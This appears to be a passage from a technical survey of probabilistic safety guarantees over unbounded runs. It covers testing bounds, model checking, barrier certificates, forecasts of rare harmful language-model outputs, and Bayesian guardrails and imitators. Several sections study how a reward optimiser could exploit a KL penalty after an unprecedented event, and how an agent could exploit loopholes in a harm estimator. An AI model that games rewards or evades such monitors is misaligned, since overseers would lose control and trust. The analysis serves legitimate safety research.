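The contracting network without a gain limit was slightly more accurate than an LSTM of similar size, so contraction itself did not visibly reduce accuracy here. But vibrations die away, and a contracting model suits a system in which the effect of the past fades. When errors occur at every step, the gain limit alone also allows larger output changes in longer runs. An error of 0.01 at each of 10,000 steps has a root-sum-square size of 1, so a gain of 10 would by itself permit a change of 10 in a single output. Contraction gives a bound that does not grow with length, provided the designer knows the contraction rate.

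Contraction conditions that rule out fewer stable networks can reduce the loss of accuracy. An earlier type of contracting network had an error of 24% on the F-16 data. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, derive sharp conditions for two common kinds of recurrent network and report competitive accuracy in classifying images. Those tests do not require the network to remember anything for thousands of steps, and contraction should reduce accuracy most on tasks that do.

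## What can finite data show about an unbounded run?

The proofs so far depend on bounds that hold at every state and every future step, such as the largest possible gust or the largest error of a learned model. An engineer who only tests a system has a finite record of what it did and no such bound.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails each independent trial with the same unknown probability p. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the system would be less than 5% likely to pass all n trials if p were above 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

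The guard that Shen and colleagues built had no failures in 515 pairs of runs with GPT-5.5. If the pairs were independent, the bound would be 3/515, or 0.58%. But they consist of five repetitions of each of 103 cases, and a guard that handles a case correctly once will probably do so again. If the cases are independent but the repetitions are not, the engineer can keep one repetition of each case, which leaves 103 trials and a bound of 2.9%. This bound is valid however strongly the repetitions depend on one another, but it applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the 103 cases, and a benchmark is not a random sample of what users will ask.

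The bound guarantees little about a long run. A clean test of n steps barely rules out a constant hazard of 3/n per step, and at that hazard the chance of surviving another n steps is only 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a run of N steps has at most a 1% chance of failing, an engineer needs about 300 clean runs of N steps each, so the test could never finish for an unbounded run.

More testing lowers the bound on the hazard but never brings it to zero, and any constant hazard above zero makes eventual failure certain. A Bayesian calculation gives the same result. If an observer starts with a uniform prior over constant hazards between 0 and 1, then after t steps without failure the probability of failure at the next step is 1/(t + 2). These probabilities shrink but have an infinite sum, so the observer grows more confident about each next step while remaining certain that the system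 will eventually fail. The conclusion changes only if the prior gives some probability to a hazard of exactly zero.

### Two buildings that look the same

Letting a learning algorithm choose what to try does not solve the problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this with a pair of environments like these. Two buildings each have a room A and a room B. A robot starts in room A and can stay there or move to room B, which it cannot leave. In the first building, the floor of room A is sound and the floor of room B collapses with probability δ at each step. In the second, the floors are swapped. Choosing the room with the sound floor keeps the robot safe forever with probability one, while choosing the other room makes it certain to fall eventually.

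Suppose the robot can practise for 1,000 steps, restarting at any time, and δ is one in a million. With probability at least 99.9%, no floor collapses during practice. The robot then gets the same data in both buildings, so it follows the same strategy in both. If that strategy has a 90% chance of staying in room A for as long as the floor holds, it has at most a 10% chance of lasting safety in the building where room A is the dangerous one. Choosing a room by coin toss gives the robot a 50% chance in either building, and no strategy does better than 50% in both.

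A few million steps of practice would probably reveal this δ. But for any amount of practice, some δ is too small to show up, so nobody can say in advance how much is enough.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows how general the problem is. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for stating requirements on infinite trajectories, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Yang and colleagues call a requirement learnable if some algorithm can find a nearly optimal strategy, with any desired accuracy and confidence, in every environment with finitely many states. The number of samples may grow polynomially with the accuracy, the confidence and the size of the environment, but it may not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

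They prove that an LTL requirement is learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps H after which every trajectory has definitely met or broken it. For example, "the car stays in its lane for 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "the car always stays in its lane" and "the car eventually reaches its destination" are not.

To prove the negative half, they show that for every requirement that is not finitary, some trajectory repeats a loop forever, and an exit from the loop would reverse the verdict after any number of rounds. They then build a pair of environments in which the robot circles this loop. In each round, one action leads with probability p to the desired exit, and another leads with the same probability to the exit it should avoid. The environments differ only in which action leads to which exit. An algorithm that may fail with probability at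 most η needs at least ln(2η)/ln(1 − p) samples. With η at 5%, that is 2.3 million samples if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. When they ran existing algorithms on such a pair, the number of samples needed rose steadily as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

Finitary requirements avoid this problem because a danger is either common enough to appear in the data or too rare to matter within H steps. If the robot has to survive only 1,000 steps, choosing the wrong room gives it a 0.1% chance of falling.

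The 2021 framework paper reaches the same conclusion for safety requirements as a class, a result that Yang and colleagues describe as a weaker version of their theorem. It also explains why reinforcement learning has such guarantees for discounted rewards. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step without a fall, with a discount factor of 0.99. If δ is one in a million, choosing the wrong room reduces the total reward by only about 0.01%, so an algorithm that chooses it is still nearly optimal. The paper proves that no discounted reward can replace "always safe" for all transition probabilities.

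The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment. An engineer who can rule out some environments beforehand may still get a guarantee for all time.

### A known minimum probability

The two buildings are hard to tell apart because δ can be arbitrarily small. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, assume a known lower bound, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability in a finite Markov chain. Statistical tests need no such knowledge for requirements over a fixed number of steps, but earlier methods for unbounded requirements needed more information than p_min, such as the number of states or the full map of possible transitions.

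Their program simulates a run and checks whether it keeps revisiting the same set of states. If one of these states had an exit, the run would take it with probability at least p_min on each visit. The chance of missing the exit in k visits to that state is therefore at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. With p_min = 0.01 and 500 visits to each state, this bound is 0.7%. The program can then stop the simulation and treat the run as staying in that set forever.

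Each simulated run now counts as a trial of an infinite run, so the 3/n rule becomes useful again. If 300 runs all settle in safe sets without a violation, the chance of ever failing is at most about 1%, plus the chance of misjudging a set.

A run may circle in several sets before it reaches one it cannot leave, and the program could stop too early in any of them. Daca and colleagues therefore raise the required number of visits whenever a new set appears. If, for example, the permitted error halves each time, the errors have a finite sum, and with p_min = 0.01 each new set adds only about 69 required visits per state.

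*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) extends the idea to systems in which an agent chooses actions. Its method requires trying an action in a state at least ln δ/ln(1 − p_min) times, where δ is now the permitted error. In the two buildings, if any weak floor is known to collapse with probability at least 0.01 per step, 459 steps in room A without a collapse justify 99% confidence that its floor is sound.

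The assumption rules out the dangers that are too rare for the test to find, so setting p_min too high can produce a false guarantee. Suppose the engineer declares 0.01 but the floor collapses with probability 0.0001 at each step. The floor survives a 500-step test 95% of the time, and the program then certifies the room as safe even though the robot is certain to fall eventually.

Daca and colleagues consider p_min easy to find in many applications, because a designer can read it off the program that describes the system, and chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates. p_min is much less useful for a language model. Ordinary sampling gives every token some positive probability, but the smallest of these may be far too small for a test to detect, and when the context window is long, the same context hardly ever occurs twice. If disturbances are continuous, each next state has probability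 zero and no p_min exists.

### Filling the gaps between samples

For continuous states, data-driven barrier methods usually assume that nearby states behave similarly. Salamati and Zamani, in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, use this assumption to certify a system whose equations they treat as unknown. They sample states at random, observe where each leads under a sample of disturbances, and fit a polynomial barrier certificate that meets its conditions at the sampled states with some margin. A known Lipschitz constant L extends the conditions to the states in between if the margin exceeds L times the largest gap in the data, as in the grid checks for neural certificates.

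Suppose the lane-keeping car behaves normally except in a strip one hundred-millionth of a unit wide, where a fault throws it out of the lane. A million random test positions would all miss the strip with probability 99.5%, but a car that wanders continuously around the lane forever will almost surely land in it. A Lipschitz constant of 2 rules out such a fault, because the car's next position could not change that much over so short a distance.

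The bound covers every horizon only if the certificate's expected value never rises, a condition that Salamati and Zamani's example does not meet. The example has two water tanks with levels around 2 metres, and the danger zone begins when both reach 9 metres. Using more than a million samples, the method certifies with over 99% confidence that the levels have at least a 90% probability of avoiding this zone for five steps, or half a second. The true probability is practically 100%, since the first tank cannot rise much above 3 metres in that time. More data could not extend the guarantee to all time, because the model adds Gaussian noise at every step, which makes the levels certain to reach the zone eventually.

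Even the five-step result seems to need more data than the paper used. The formula for the largest gap is ε^(1/n), where n is the number of state variables and ε bounds the probability that a random state breaks a condition. This formula suits a state space with sides of length 1, but each tank level ranges over 9 metres, so the gap is about nine times as large. The allowance for the gap rises from 0.09 to about 0.8, above the margin of 0.11. Passing the corrected check would take more than 50 times as many samples.

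The same formula limits the number of variables the method can handle. The example has two variables and an ε of 0.000065. To keep the gap equally small with ten variables, ε would have to be about 10⁻²¹, which no feasible number of samples could establish. Parallel computing does not remove the need for these samples, although Salamati and Zamani expect the method to suit large systems because its steps can run in parallel.

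The constant L must also come from a source other than the samples. The paper's value of 11.03 appears to come from the tanks' own equations, which the method is not supposed to use. The paper also assumes a limit on how much the certificate's next value varies with the disturbance, and checks this limit with data. Such a check can miss a jump that occurs once in a million draws, even if that jump accounts for most of the variance. The limit is therefore another tail assumption, this one about disturbances rather than gaps between states.

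A newer tool, *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2026), learns a barrier from a finite set of recorded transitions and requires it to work for every system in a set around the one estimated from the data. The user can enlarge this set to allow for behaviour unlike the data, but the guarantee still assumes that the set contains the real system. Wu and colleagues' procedure relies less on its samples, which certify only the finite part of the run that leads into an invariant set. After that, safety follows from known equations and a known bound on disturbances.

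### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Developers of language models rarely know a useful p_min or Lipschitz constant. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test to a much larger number of queries.

They first estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can look harmless in a single trial and still have a probability of one in a thousand. They then ask how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel for the score

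ψ = −log(−log p),

where p is the elicitation probability. The logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is then roughly a straight line for high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The method assumes that −log p, where p is the probability of the behaviour on the riskiest query, falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries, 10⁻¹ for 100,000 and about 32% for a million. The forecast always approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. The method therefore cannot predict that a behaviour will never occur, and if some mechanism caps the risk at a low level, it will eventually overestimate that risk.

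Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p using all the test queries rather than the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
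|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were small because the probabilities were tiny. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

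Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled answers instead and counted those that contained a key term. In that test, the average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The largest extrapolation was a factor of about a thousand. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but the forecast would still depend on ten points and the assumed shape. If one query in ten million is of a far more dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss that kind, and the fitted line will not reflect it. The experiments also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model.

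A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), reduces the number of samples each estimate needs. The researchers alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so a harmful answer that is 100,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

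Testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear under repeated ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled per request. For Phi-4, rephrasing one request raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, although the new wording was not designed as an attack.

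Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, and found the predictions reliable. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, using 30% to make the prediction and 70% to check it. This test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and nearly every request in it also appeared in the first group with different wording.

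Their experiments cover single answers from models that do not reason first. They propose to extend the method to conversations by multiplying the weights from all the turns, but these products can vary enormously. Suppose the weight at each turn is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, independently of the other turns. The product has a mean of 1 after any number of turns, but the mean of its square grows by a factor of 1.25 per turn and reaches about five billion after 100 turns. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

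## Which guarantees do learned predictors have over infinitely many predictions?

The methods in the last section used a fixed dataset. A predictor can also keep learning as it runs, by checking each forecast against what happens next. For some such predictors, theorems bound the total error over infinitely many predictions without any assumption about late steps.

### Weighting hypotheses

A *Bayesian mixture* starts from a finite or countable list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, given the history. Each also has a *prior weight*, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each symbol, the predictor multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again.

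Suppose a predictor forecasts at each step whether an administrator will delete a database. One hypothesis is that she is careful and never deletes it, and the other is that she is careless and deletes it with probability 0.01 at each step. Each hypothesis starts with weight ½, so the first forecast of a deletion is 0.5%. If she deletes nothing for 100 steps, the weight of the careless hypothesis falls to 27% and the forecast to 0.27%. After 500 steps without a deletion, the weight is 0.65% and the forecast is 0.0065%.

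### Why the total error is finite

Let μ be the true process and ξ the mixture. The usual measure of error at one step is the *relative entropy*

d = Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols x. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat.

If the true process is one of the hypotheses and has prior weight w, the expected total of these errors over all time is at most ln(1/w). Solomonoff published a version of this result in 1978, and Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, builds on it. The derivation, which *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* contains in full, is short:

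1. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w times the true process. For every sequence of n symbols, ξ(sequence) is therefore at least w × μ(sequence), and ln(μ/ξ) is at most ln(1/w).
2. The probability of a sequence is the product of its one-step probabilities, so ln(μ/ξ) for the sequence is the sum of the one-step values of ln(μ/ξ).
3. On average over the sequences that the true process produces, each one-step value equals the expected error at that step. The expected errors from step 1 to step n therefore add up to at most ln(1/w).

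For w = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), the limit is 20 ln 2, or about 14 nats. If the administrator in the example is careful, the errors over all time add up to exactly ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps n, so it also covers an infinite run. It implies that the errors are summable, whereas earlier proofs had to assume that hazards are summable. The bound holds even if the true process changes over time, provided that one of the hypotheses includes the change. Hutter also shows that the expected number of steps at which a forecast probability is wrong by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With w = 2⁻²⁰ and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is about 1,386 steps over an infinite run.

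The bound does not restrict when the errors occur. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 2⁻²⁰, and all the others agree with it for a century. The true hypothesis then predicts a flood with certainty, while the others rule it out. The mixture gives the flood a probability of about one in a million, so the entire loss of about 14 nats allowed by the bound occurs on the day of the flood, when an accurate prediction matters most.

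The limit also applies only to an average over possible runs. For a single run, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most e × ln(6/δ) × (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)). For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 1%, this is about 333 nats.

The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses is called *realisability*, and the bound fails without it. Suppose a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 70% of the time. The mixture soon settles on 40%, the closer of the two, and after that its error is about 0.02 nats per toss. The total error passes 14 nats after about 650 tosses and keeps growing.

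### From prediction error to harm

The inequality in the first step of the derivation holds for any event, including "the system ever reaches an unsafe state". The true probability of that event is therefore at most its predicted probability divided by w.

If the true hypothesis has prior weight w = ½ and the mixture predicts harm with probability 1%, the true probability is at most 2%. If w is 2⁻²⁰, the predicted probability must be below about one in 100 million to guarantee a true probability below 1%, and a prediction of one in a million guarantees nothing. When the hypotheses are computer programs, a common choice of prior halves the weight for each extra bit of length, so a true program of only 125 bytes has a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. Data can help, because the same inequality holds from any later step with the true hypothesis's current weight in place of w. But we can't look up that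 weight without knowing which hypothesis is true.

Hutter also bounds the total loss from decisions based on the mixture. If each mistake has a loss of 1 and someone who knew the true process would make none, the mixture leads to at most 2 ln(1/w) expected mistakes, or 28 for w = 2⁻²⁰. This bound is excellent for weather forecasting but of little use for protecting a single database, which one mistake could destroy. The theorem also assumes that the decisions do not affect what happens next.

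### Acting on the forecasts

Predicted harm is always at least w times true harm, but it can exceed true harm by any factor. In an example from Hutter, the true probability of a rare symbol at step t is ½t⁻³, and a rival hypothesis gives ½t⁻². The difference between the predicted and true probabilities tends to zero, but after a long run without the symbol, the ratio of predicted to true probability grows in proportion to t.

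Overestimating a danger does no harm in a forecast, but it does when software imitates a person by sampling actions from that forecast. Suppose the administrator would never delete the database, and software takes over after watching her for 100 steps. At its first step, it deletes the database with probability 0.27%. If it stops updating its weights, that probability stays the same at every step, so it is certain to delete the database eventually. If it counts its own steps without a deletion as further evidence about her, the probability per step shrinks, but the probability that it ever deletes the database is still 27%. The guarantee of finite total error does not prevent this, because it applies only to sequences that the administrator produces.

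An optimiser can make the problem worse. Developers often train language models to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a base model that only predicts text. The penalty is a relative entropy, so it is large for behaviour to which the base model assigns very low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty is unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people. For every hypothesis about those people, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that they will maximise reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two. If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the first. An optimiser can therefore maximise reward after the event and incur a penalty of only about 30 bits over its whole lifetime.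 More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but only extremely slowly.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of this argument. An agent played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. With a penalty budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say almost nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. A language model acting as judge preferred the base model's teacher in 89% of comparisons. The paper acknowledges that the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

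### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that asks the demonstrator to act when its leading hypotheses disagree. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by current weight and forms a *top set*. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
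2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
3. If the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose such an imitator replaces the careful administrator from the start, with α = 0.001. Across the hypotheses in its top set, the lowest probability of a deletion is 0 and the lowest probability of no deletion is 0.99. The imitator therefore never deletes the database by itself, and it asks her to choose at the remaining 1% of steps, which are the only steps it learns from. After 688 choices without a deletion, which take roughly 69,000 steps, the careless hypothesis drops out of the top set and the imitator stops asking.

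The true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.8% here. As long as it does, the imitator itself is never more likely to choose an action than the demonstrator would be. The imitator therefore has probability zero, at every step, of choosing an action that the demonstrator would never take.

Asking at every step would achieve the same, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit the requests. If θ is the probability of asking at a step and A is the number of actions, then

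expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ (A/α³) × (24/w + 12).

The probability of asking must therefore tend to zero, though the number of requests can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but there would be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the total would grow without limit.

In their simulated test, the imitator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 hypotheses about the demonstrator and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this case is about 10⁵⁰, so the guarantee is far weaker than the simulated results.

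The bound is even weaker for events that are unlikely under the demonstrator but not impossible. For a fixed number of steps, the imitator's probability of causing such an event tends to zero as the demonstrator's does, but very slowly. In the administrator example with 1,000 steps, the theorem guarantees that the imitator's probability is below 1% only if the administrator's is below about 10^(−990,000). The bound also grows with the number of steps, so over an infinite run it is useful only for events with probability exactly zero under the demonstrator. It holds only if the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

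*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that a penalty based on this cautious imitator is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator, as long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set. Nobody has tested this on a language model, because no practical approximation of the imitator exists.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an algorithm can ask a mentor for help less and less often. They maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, which is the survival probability from the second section. In general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online algorithm could learn, both the rate of asking and the shortfall from the mentor's performance tend to zero as the horizon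 grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives bounds for classes with a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of complexity. Its algorithm can also ask for help when the current state is too far from the states where it has seen the mentor act.

### A limit on harm from any proposed action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same top set to judge actions that another system proposes. Each hypothesis is now a theory of the world that gives a probability of harm for every action. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no action at any step has a true probability of harm above the highest probability that any theory in the top set gives for it. A *guardrail* can therefore block every action for which this highest value exceeds some threshold C.

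The proof uses Ville's inequality. The expected value of 1 divided by the true theory's weight never rises, so the probability that this weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The data don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. For independent data from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove that the single theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm is eventually enough, but they don't establish how much data this takes.

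An engineer who chooses α must know a lower limit on w. That limit plays the same role as p_min, since it excludes dangers to which the prior gives too little weight. This is why the result doesn't conflict with the example of the two buildings in the previous section, where no amount of practice could guarantee lasting safety because the danger might be too rare to notice.

The guarantee about the estimate holds forever, but C limits the risk of each action separately. To bound the total risk over an unbounded run, the thresholds would need to have a finite sum. The guardrail would then soon block every action unless all the theories in the top set assigned harm a probability near zero.

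The experiment simulates a gambler with ten slot machines. Each machine's average reward depends on ten known yes-or-no features and on which of them count toward the reward, which is unknown and has 1,024 possibilities. Episodes last up to 25 steps, but a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the predicted harm over all theories.

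The guarantee applies only to small, cautious values of α. With equal prior weights, δ = 5% requires α below 0.00005. With large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%.

### Computation and missing hypotheses

The experiment's set of theories includes the true one and is small enough for exact calculation. Neither condition is likely to hold for a guardrail that judges real actions. Exact Bayesian weights are generally intractable, and Bengio and colleagues write that the top set is much harder to approximate than the weights. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the required quantities, but the theorem does not cover the network's errors. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

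If no theory is exactly right, the weights for independent data concentrate on the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Such a theory can still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the true risk is one in a million per step. One theory puts the risk at one in a billion and is otherwise perfect, so its relative entropy is about 0.000006 nats per step. Another has the correct risk but gives a fair coin a 51% chance of landing heads, so its relative entropy is 0.0002 nats per step. The weights will favour the first theory, even though it understates the risk a thousandfold.

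Hutter replies to the realisability objection that the assumption is not a serious constraint if the list of hypotheses is large enough, for example if it contains every computable process. With a larger list, it is more plausible that the truth is included, but the truth's weight w is usually tiny, and the bound on requests for help grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the assumption is often unrealistic. They hope that an approximately correct hypothesis will be enough, but they have not proved this.

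In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a neural network that approximates Bayesian forecasts and whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. They argue that such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger from a guardrail. At every step of training, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The paper gives reasons to expect R and C to be small but does not measure either.

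Bengio and colleagues reply to the objection about computation that approximation errors call for wide safety margins and for withholding uncertain answers, but do not by themselves create an incentive for the network to steer events. This is a fair reply to a worry about hidden goals, but it does not restore the bound on true harm. They define safety relative to the ideal Bayesian forecast rather than the truth, exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and leave open whether the ideal forecast would reflect the relevant dangers.

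### A fixed error rate on any sequence

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no true hypothesis at all. Their method predicts a set of values, such as a range for tomorrow's volatility of a share price, and makes an error if the true value falls outside it. The user chooses a target error rate a. The method keeps a working level a(t), where a lower level means a larger set, and updates it after each prediction:

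a(t+1) = a(t) + γ(a − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005.

The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the method predicts the set of all values, so it cannot make an error and the level rises. Above 1, it predicts the empty set, so it always makes an error and the level falls. The total change in the level is γ times the difference between the target number of errors and the actual number, so this difference is also limited. If the level starts at 0.1, the number of errors always stays within 181 of 10% of the predictions. After a million predictions, the error rate is between 9.98% and 10.02%, even if an adversary chose the data.

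In a test on the volatility of 12 stocks, the method's error rate over two-year windows stayed close to 10%. A version with a fixed level often failed on the stock of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee doesn't restrict when errors happen. If conditions suddenly change so that every prediction except the set of all values is wrong, the method makes 23 errors in a row from its starting level before it falls back on that set. All 23 could come during the same storm. The guarantee also counts a small miss the same as a disastrous one. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a correct long-run error rate does not make any individual prediction reliable or informative. For example, a method that predicts all values nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise has an error rate of exactly 10%.

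Holding the error rate so close to the target also forces the method to compensate for luck, for example by making its sets too large after a run of chance errors. If each prediction had an independent 10% chance of error, the number of errors in a million predictions would have a standard deviation of 300, but the method must stay within 181 of the target. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can keep the error rate after T predictions within a multiple of 1/√T of the target on any data, without increasing the order of magnitude of its errors on independent data. Any faster convergence makes those errors larger. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the error count is about to leave the permitted range. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026)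 extends the long-run guarantee to cases where the predictor gets only partial feedback.

Any positive target still permits infinitely many errors in an unbounded run. If the target is zero and the level again starts at 0.1, the update rule makes at most 21 errors, however long it runs. But after a 21st error, every prediction it makes includes all possible outcomes.

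## What does a finite certified horizon guarantee, and what does it leave out?

The lane-keeping car in Gaussian noise is certain to leave its lane eventually, but it will very probably stay inside for the next minute. An engineer can make the second claim precise by proving a bound on the probability of a violation within a finite number of steps, T, called the *certified horizon*.

The proof covers only the first T steps, so it needs no assumption about later ones. The hazards over those T steps always have a finite sum, even if the sum over an infinite run would diverge. If the hazard is at most one in a million at each of the first 1,000 steps, the risk over those steps is at most 0.1%, regardless of what happens later.

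Unbounded noise does little harm for the same reason. If gusts are Gaussian, the probability of one exceeding five standard deviations is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per step, so the chance of meeting one in 1,000 steps is below 0.06%. An engineer can count every such gust as a failure and still have a useful bound. But the engineer has to know how rare large gusts are. If they are a hundred times as common as they would be under the Gaussian model, the chance of meeting one in 1,000 steps rises to about 6%.

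### A certificate that may rise

The stochastic barrier certificates in the earlier sections must never rise on average. If the safe set is bounded and the noise does not fade anywhere in it, no such certificate gives a useful bound. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan credit both this result and the usual remedy to Harold Kushner, who studied the stability of random systems in the 1960s (*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, 2019).

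The remedy, which Zhi and colleagues used for neural certificates, lets the certificate's expected value rise by up to c at each step. As before, B is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, but at every safe state x it now has to satisfy only

E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x) + c.

Then, from a starting state x₀,

P(violation within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

To see why, suppose the gambler whose bets have no expected profit also receives an allowance of c after every round. After t rounds, the allowance still to come is c(T − t). Each payment adds c to her fortune and subtracts c from the remaining allowance, so the sum of the two has no expected gain. This sum is never negative, and it starts at B(x₀) + cT. A violation brings her fortune, B, to at least 1, so the sum is also at least 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a violation within T rounds is therefore at most B(x₀)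 + cT.

The proof stops each run at its first violation. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) points out that the system therefore does not have to stay inside a robust invariant set.

Researchers call a process that may rise in this way a *c-martingale*. In *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake used the idea to bound the probability that a robot leaves a given region within a finite time. Their program searches for certificates of exponential form.

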